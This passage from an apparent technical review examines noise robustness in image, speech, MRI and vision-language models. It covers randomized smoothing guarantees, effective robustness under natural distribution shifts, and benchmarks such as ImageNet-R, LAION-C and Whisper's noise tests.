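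Training with noise gave some protection against attacks. The next table shows accuracy for versions of ResNet-50 under two attacks. One limits the total length of the change to 0.12, and the other limits the change in each pixel value to 0.001.

| Training | Clean images | Attack with limited length | Attack with limited change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
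| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training helped without reducing accuracy on clean images, but adversarial training gave far more protection against the second attack. Compared with Gaussian training, learned noise raised the breaking point in Gaussian noise by more than 80% but added only about a point of accuracy under either attack. Much better tolerance of heavy noise may therefore bring little extra resistance to attack.

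Sutton and colleagues are more pessimistic. When they trained networks for CIFAR-10 with large random noise, accuracy dropped sharply and the share of images open to attack did not fall significantly. Overall, the link between the two kinds of robustness is reliable for small noise and small attacks but does not extend to corruption in general.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned tolerance of noise into a guarantee against attacks. Their method adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary network and answers with the most common class. Suppose the network gives that class to noisy copies with probability p, where p is more than one half. The vote then has the same winner for every change to the image shorter than

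R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the radius R is 0.58.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues consider all the networks that give the winning class probability p and find the one that an attack of length r would hurt most. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, which reduces the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than R. In the example, an attack of length 0.3 can reduce the probability from 99% to 87% at worst, so the winner does not change.

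Ford and colleagues had to assume that an ordinary network's errors fill a half-space. In randomized smoothing, the half-space is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for decision boundaries of any shape. However, it covers only the majority vote over noisy copies, not the network that classifies each copy. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

The exact value of p is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower limit on its probability. If that limit is one half or less, the method gives no answer. It has at most a 0.1% chance of reporting too large a radius.

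The vote is useful only if the network usually classifies noisy copies correctly, so they trained a ResNet-50 with noise of the same sigma. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size. The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images, with the best sigma for each radius.

| Guaranteed radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Sigma |
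|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but reduces accuracy on unattacked images. The radii are also small. A change of length 1 could raise one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, it would change each value by less than one brightness level out of 256. Dense fog changes an image far more, so the guarantee does not cover it.

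Certification took 110 seconds per image on a graphics card. Adding more copies increases the guaranteed radius only slowly. Even if all the copies agree, 1,000 copies can guarantee a radius of at most about 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies about 3.8σ. Voting without a guarantee took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies at σ = 0.25, but it gave no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%. An attacker can also prevent an answer by changing an image until the vote is almost tied, even though the guarantee still holds.

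Sutton and colleagues argue that methods based on random sampling may need exponentially many samples, because random draws rarely hit an adversarial example. This objection does not apply to smoothing's guarantee, which requires estimating p at a fixed sigma, not finding an adversarial example. The number of noisy copies needed for that estimate does not depend on the number of pixels.

### Newer guarantees

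Researchers have recently tried to avoid noise training and use fewer noisy copies. One approach passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, often a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). An ordinary pretrained classifier can then label the cleaned copies. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, well above that of the ResNet-50 Cohen and colleagues used. The paper reports that extra denoising steps can reduce accuracy because they introduce more randomness.

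The cleaned copies also differ from real photographs. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) traced this difference to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. They trained the classifier on the cleaned copies that confused it most and reported the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

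*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. The method approximates the network near each image by a linear function, calculates how noise would spread the class scores, and samples from that much simpler distribution. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices and did not require noise training. But the method controls sampling error only for the approximation, not for the real network's vote, so the reported radius could be too large if the linear approximation is poor. The original method does not have this risk.

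Another approach uses no noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the length of the change in the input. A large enough gap between the top two class scores then guarantees with certainty, after a single pass through the network, that no change within a given radius will alter the answer. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type, and 41.0% accuracy without an attack. Cohen and colleagues reported higher figures for smoothing in 2019, with 37% certified accuracy and 57% without an attack, but smoothing needs thousands of passes per image and leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

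## Noise tests and distribution shifts that occur naturally

In a noise test, the experimenter sets the exact strength of the disturbance. Data usually change for more ordinary reasons, for example because a different photographer takes the pictures, a hospital replaces a scanner, or people talk in the background of a recording. These changes are called natural distribution shifts because nobody altered the inputs to test the model. Training with noise only partly protects a model against other artificial corruptions, so a good score on a noise test may be even weaker evidence of how the model will handle natural shifts.

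A model can do well on noisy inputs for at least three reasons. Its training data may have contained similar noise, its training data may have been more varied, or it may be more accurate on everything. Training on similar noise should help with noisy inputs and little else, while varied training data should help with many kinds of change. A model that is only more accurate should do no better on new data than any other model with the same clean accuracy.

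### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Some classifiers had ordinary training, while others had training designed to make them robust or far more training data than ImageNet provides. Most conditions were artificial, with noise, blur, simulated weather or deliberate attacks, but seven were natural shifts.

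The simplest natural shift is ImageNetV2, for which researchers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to obtain new photographs of the same classes. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new photographs are not inherently harder to recognise. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and four other tests use video frames. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Newer networks gained at least 8 percentage points on it for every extra point on ImageNet, so its photographs seem to be hard mainly for networks like the one used to select them.

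Classifiers that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on new photographs. For the 78 classifiers with ordinary training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding), and the fit for ObjectNet was nearly as close (r² = 0.95). A method that raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 may therefore have made the classifier better in general without making it any more robust. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues define

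effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected from the clean score.

The expected accuracy comes from a straight line fitted to the ordinary classifiers after each accuracy a is converted to ln(a/(1 − a)). This conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain.

Suppose classifier A falls from 80% accuracy on clean data to 75% on shifted data, and classifier B falls from 90% to 76%. B is still one point more accurate on the shifted data. But if ordinary classifiers with the same clean accuracies typically score 70% and 80% on the shifted data, A's effective robustness is +5 points and B's is −4.

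A method with positive effective robustness may still not be useful, because it may lower accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data with the method minus the accuracy without it. In one video test, a classifier had to be right on every frame in a group of neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than other networks with equally poor clean scores, but gave fewer right answers than the same networks with ordinary training.

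Taori and colleagues examined whether artificial tests predict natural robustness by comparing each specially trained classifier's effective robustness to image corruptions with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Several classifiers were much more robust to corruptions than their clean accuracy predicted but had little or no advantage on ImageNetV2.

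A low correlation was likely in any case, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varied, which left little for another test to predict. Among the more accurate classifiers, the most robust had an effective robustness of only 1.1 to 2.1 points, and all of them had been trained on much more data. One of them, EfficientNet-L2, lost 7.5 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from its clean accuracy.

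Averaging over many corruptions could hide a few that predict accuracy on new photographs well. Accuracy on images with altered brightness or Gaussian blur was a better predictor than accuracy under most other corruptions. But classifiers trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs.

### Paintings, blurry photographs and shopfronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) dispute the conclusion that robustness to artificial changes does not carry over to naturally occurring shifts. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they collected ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet annotators had been told to collect only photographs, so most renditions look very different from the training images. The table gives error rates for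 ResNet-50 on the same 200 classes.

| Training | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial | 25.1% | 68.6% |

DeepAugment makes a distorted copy of each training photograph by passing it through a network that reproduces images and disturbing the network's internal calculations. Together with AugMix, it cut the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 percentage points. Greater overall accuracy can't explain the gain, because the error on ordinary photographs stayed almost the same. Artificial changes to training images can therefore help with a natural shift, but noise helped little, as speckle noise reduced the error by only 1.8 points.

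Adversarial training had the smallest gap between error on ImageNet-R and error on ordinary photographs, 43.5 points compared with 56.0 for standard training. It also had the highest error on ImageNet-R. The gap shrank only because the error on ordinary photographs tripled, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of robustness.

Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, so the two groups agree that the method works there. They also found an adversarially trained network that, unlike the one in the table, did better than its ordinary counterpart, by 5.7 points. The two groups disagree mostly about which natural shift to treat as typical. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same kind as ImageNet's, whereas ImageNet-R changes textures and colours, which artificial image changes also disturb.

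Hendrycks and colleagues found that artificial and natural changes matched most closely for blur. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that had improved accuracy on ImageNet-C also improved accuracy on these photographs.

Their collection of shopfronts from Google StreetView gave a different result. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise types of business from pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, then changed one condition at a time.

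| Training | Error on similar pictures | Older camera | Pictures from 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

Changing the camera or the year hardly affected the error, but the error doubled in France, where shops and buildings look different. Learning to tolerate damaged pixels does not teach a network to recognize unfamiliar shops and buildings. Noise training made the network slightly worse in every column, and even AugMix gained only 1.3 points in France.

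A fourth collection showed clothes at different sizes and from different viewpoints, some of them partly hidden. Noise training raised the average score there from 55.1 to 55.8, but it raised the score on ordinary pictures more, from 77.6 to 78.9. The improvement on unfamiliar pictures therefore looks like a by-product of better general performance.

Neither group tested photographs with natural noise, such as grainy pictures taken at night, though these would be the closest natural counterpart of a noise test. The results for blur give some reason to expect that noise training would help with them.

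### Corruptions that web images already contain

ImageNet-C tests a model on unfamiliar corruptions only if the model did not see them in training. That was a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet alone, but many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the web. *LAION-C* reports that searching one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms easily turned up noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. The paper concludes that a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

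The search found such pictures but did not establish how common they are or how much they improve a model's score. A statistical comparison found that the web collection is closer to ImageNet-C than to a new benchmark, also called LAION-C, which the researchers designed to be unfamiliar. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections differ in the features a network extracts from them, was about 40 between the web collection and ImageNet-C and about 70 between the web collection and the new benchmark.

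The new benchmark uses 16 everyday classes and six distortions at five strengths each. One distortion rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other pictures, one shifts strips sideways as in a digital glitch, one redraws the picture in short vertical lines, and one changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The other two cover the picture with geometric shapes or with small patches cut from other photographs. The table gives accuracy averaged over all strengths for some of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, and for 19 people who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

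| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | EVA-G, a large image classifier | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitch | 20.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Checkerboard | 23.4% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Shapes | 21.2% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
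| Patches | 7.0% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| All six | 19.9% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

In the 2021 experiments with pixel noise, people tolerated far more noise than standard networks. In *LAION-C*, the best model scored higher overall than the best person. Its lead came from the last three distortions, while the best person did better on the mosaic and glitch distortions. The paper suggests that models recognise heavily covered objects partly from the remaining background, such as water around a boat, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that they are better at recognising the object itself.

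A large vision transformer's average accuracy rose from 57% to 88% after further training on pictures with the same six distortions. The distorted pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them. As with noise, much of the original loss in accuracy came from the model's unfamiliarity with the distortions.

Models still ranked similarly on the old and new corruptions. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs came in the same order on both. Familiarity with ImageNet-C's particular corruptions may inflate scores on it, but since those scores also predict scores on very different corruptions, better models seem to cope better with distorted pictures in general. However, none of the new distortions is additive noise or a natural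 shift, so the new benchmark extends the test only to stranger artificial changes.

### Speech in background noise

Noise tests of speech recognition offer a clearer comparison between narrow and broad training. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper, a system trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts from the internet. They compared it with 14 other models on LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read speech. Twelve of those models had trained on LibriSpeech, and the other two, from NVIDIA, had trained on a mixture of collections that included it. Whisper had not used the LibriSpeech training set.

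They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken. To each recording they added either white noise, the audio equivalent of independent pixel noise, or the murmur of a crowded pub. They set the strength by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, the speech is 10,000 times as powerful as the noise. At 10 decibels it is ten times as powerful, and at 0 decibels the two are equally powerful.

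At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, many of the other models made fewer errors than Whisper. Their errors increased faster as the noise grew, and all 14 did worse than Whisper in pub noise once the ratio fell below 10 decibels. The NVIDIA models did best in light noise. The second-best model in light noise had been fine-tuned only on LibriSpeech, and its errors increased even faster. A test at a single noise level could therefore have favored either Whisper's training or that of the other models, depending on the level.

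Whisper was less accurate than many of its rivals when there was almost no noise, so higher overall accuracy can't explain its lead in heavy noise. Two other explanations are still possible, both based on its training recordings from the internet. These recordings contain traffic, music and chatter, so Whisper had probably learned from speech in similar noise. They also cover many speakers, microphones and rooms. The first Whisper models were trained without artificial changes to the data, but the version behind most of the published results used SpecAugment, which hides parts of the sound from the model during training. This may also have helped it tolerate noise.

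Whisper also did well when the recordings themselves changed. Radford and colleagues compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech that had the same error rate as Whisper on that dataset.

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean speech | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Conversations at home (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
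| Average of 13 collections other than clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Because the clean scores are equal, the difference directly measures effective robustness. The smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, more than twice that of the best LibriSpeech-trained model, but roughly matched that model on the other collections.

In this case, the models that tolerated added noise better also tolerated natural shifts better. But the comparison is between one family of broadly trained models and a group whose training was mostly narrow. If broad training causes both kinds of robustness, a noise test can distinguish the two groups and still be useless for choosing between two broadly trained systems.

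### A reversal in brain scans

More training data does not always make a model more tolerant of noise. In *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data*, Roberts, John and colleagues (2026) trained two models to identify a person's sex from a brain MRI scan. One was a convolutional network pretrained on the UK Biobank, a very large British collection of health data, and the other was a small "spectral" transformer trained from scratch. Both learned from the same set of 566 scans without added noise, and each was tested on scans held out from its training.

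The researchers then added noise to the test scans only. MRI images show the magnitude of a signal that has two components, each with Gaussian noise. The magnitude therefore has Rician noise, which brightens dark areas instead of averaging out because it cannot push a value below zero.

The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model correctly ranks two randomly chosen scans, one from each sex. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

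| Signal-to-noise ratio | Pretrained convolutional network | Spectral transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| 9 | 0.991 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.930 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.883 |
| 1/4 | 0.308 | 0.795 |
| 1/9 | 0.454 | 0.747 |

The pretrained network was clearly better, and barely affected by the noise, at ratios down to 4. At a ratio of 1 it could no longer tell the sexes apart at all, while the small transformer was still right in 88% of such comparisons. The first three rows show no sign of this collapse, so a stress test that stopped at 4 would have favoured the wrong model for heavy noise.

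None of the three explanations fits this result, because neither model had trained with added noise and the one with more data and higher clean accuracy did worse. The difference probably comes from how each model first processes the scan. The spectral transformer starts by reducing it to 64 numbers, each a weighted sum over all 884,736 points of the image, so most of the random variation cancels. The convolutional network starts from small neighbourhoods, where heavy noise leaves little to recognise. At a ratio of 1/4, the correlation between individual points in the noisy and original scans was only 0.04.

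The comparison has two limitations. Roberts and colleagues split the scans into five test groups only once, and at a ratio of 1 the convolutional network's results differed widely between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.24. They also did not train the network on noisy scans, although training on noisy images had greatly improved convolutional networks in the experiments with photographs.

Tolerance of simulated noise also doesn't show that a model will work at another hospital. The same study includes a closer test, in which models trained on 66 patients with Parkinson's disease predicted which of 37 patients in another group would benefit from deep brain stimulation. A version of the spectral transformer had the highest AUC, 0.814, compared with 0.794 for an ordinary vision transformer. Only three of the 37 patients had not benefited, too few to show which model was better. The test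 also left out the convolutional network that had failed in noise.

### Noise tests of vision-language models

Recent vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words, tolerate moderate noise well. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten of them questions about geometry, space and simple physics, using pictures that a program generated together with the answers. They then added Gaussian noise to the pictures at three strengths and asked the same questions again. If sigma, the noise's standard deviation, is on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, these strengths are about 0.06, 0.10 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

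| Model | No noise | Sigma 15 | Sigma 25 | Sigma 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 47.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.4% | 42.4% | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
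| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4% | 41.8% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 41.8% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 39.4% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

The strongest noise lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average. Jawaid and colleagues point out that the loss does not depend on clean accuracy. The two best models had the smallest and the largest losses, and across all ten models the correlation between clean accuracy and the change was only about 0.1. Clean accuracy still predicts accuracy in noise very well. The models rank in the same order at sigma 40 as without noise, except that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drops from seventh to ninth. Comparing only the scores at sigma 40 would therefore mostly measure which model was better at the questions.

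The weaker models' small losses are also less impressive than they look, because a model that gets little information from the picture loses little accuracy when the picture becomes noisy. Some answers were so common that a model could score well by always giving the same one. An adjustment that scores this strategy at zero lowered Inkling's accuracy in the main test from 41.3% to 4.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still had 50.7%.

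In an example from *What do your logits know?* (2026), Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen3-VL-8B were asked whether a picture contained a grey sphere. Llama answered "yes" at every level of Gaussian noise, whereas Qwen switched to "no" even when the noise was fairly weak. Llama's answers don't establish that it is more robust, because a model that said "yes" to everything would give the same ones.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, guard against this by also asking the questions without any picture. They measure the damage from a corruption as

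relative corruption error = accuracy lost to the corruption / accuracy lost when the picture is removed.

On MMBench, a broad test of visual perception, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with pictures and 42.0% without. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects, it scored 35.2% with pictures and 23.8% without. A 5-point loss would therefore equal about 10% of the gain from pictures on MMBench but 44% on MMMU-Pro.

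One study applied 133 versions of 49 image changes, including four kinds of noise, and based its main results on nine openly available models. On MMBench, even strong noise and compression often did little harm. Mild glass blur, which a person might hardly notice, lowered scores by about 8 points on average. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling or bending the picture. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than all but three of the 42 corruptions at full strength. Pictures are often resized and rotated in ordinary use, so a model that passes a noise test can still fail on these common changes.

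Noise does more harm when the answer depends on fine detail. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, an older model, on pictures from closely related categories. On one set of pictures, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 96.7% without noise and fell to 91.4%, 86.8% and 81.7% with salt-and-pepper noise on 5%, 10% and 15% of the pixels. The heaviest noise lowered its accuracy by 8 and 11 points on two other sets. These losses are larger than most of the losses on the computer-drawn pictures, although the two kinds of noise are too different for an exact comparison.

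### Familiar noise, broader data or higher accuracy

Training experiments can separate the three explanations better than comparisons between finished models, which differ in size, design and data at once. The effect of familiar noise is the best established. Researchers have trained otherwise identical networks with and without noise, and those trained with noise did much better on noisy photographs but only slightly better, or no better, on paintings, shopfronts and clothes.

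A general improvement in a model can easily be mistaken for greater tolerance of noise. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trained a vision-language model to remove noise from its internal representation of a picture. On three sets of questions about moderately corrupted pictures, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points for noise, compared with 1.9 for blur, 1.5 for weather and 1.6 for digital corruption. If the training had specifically taught the model to handle noise, accuracy should have risen most for noise, so the even gains suggest that the model became somewhat better at using pictures in general.

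More data of the same kind also seems to raise accuracy without adding robustness. Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of the data. The networks with less data were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but they stayed on the same line, so their effective robustness did not change. Reducing the number of classes did not change it either. Among the finished models, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, while a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had the 2.1 points mentioned above.

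Variety therefore seems to matter more than quantity, but its benefit is hard to separate from that of training on images similar to the test's. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled ImageNet pictures reduced its error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures reduced its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram is full of drawings, toys and paintings like those in ImageNet-R, so the test may not have been a distribution shift at all for that network.

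The same doubt applies to Whisper. When Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized versions on different amounts of audio, the average error on English speech fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours to 10.9% with 54,486 hours and 9.9% with the full 681,070. Each larger sample contained more speakers, more accents and more background noise. None of these studies removed the noisy recordings from a broad training set while keeping its size and variety otherwise the same, which would show how much of the tolerance comes from the noise itself.
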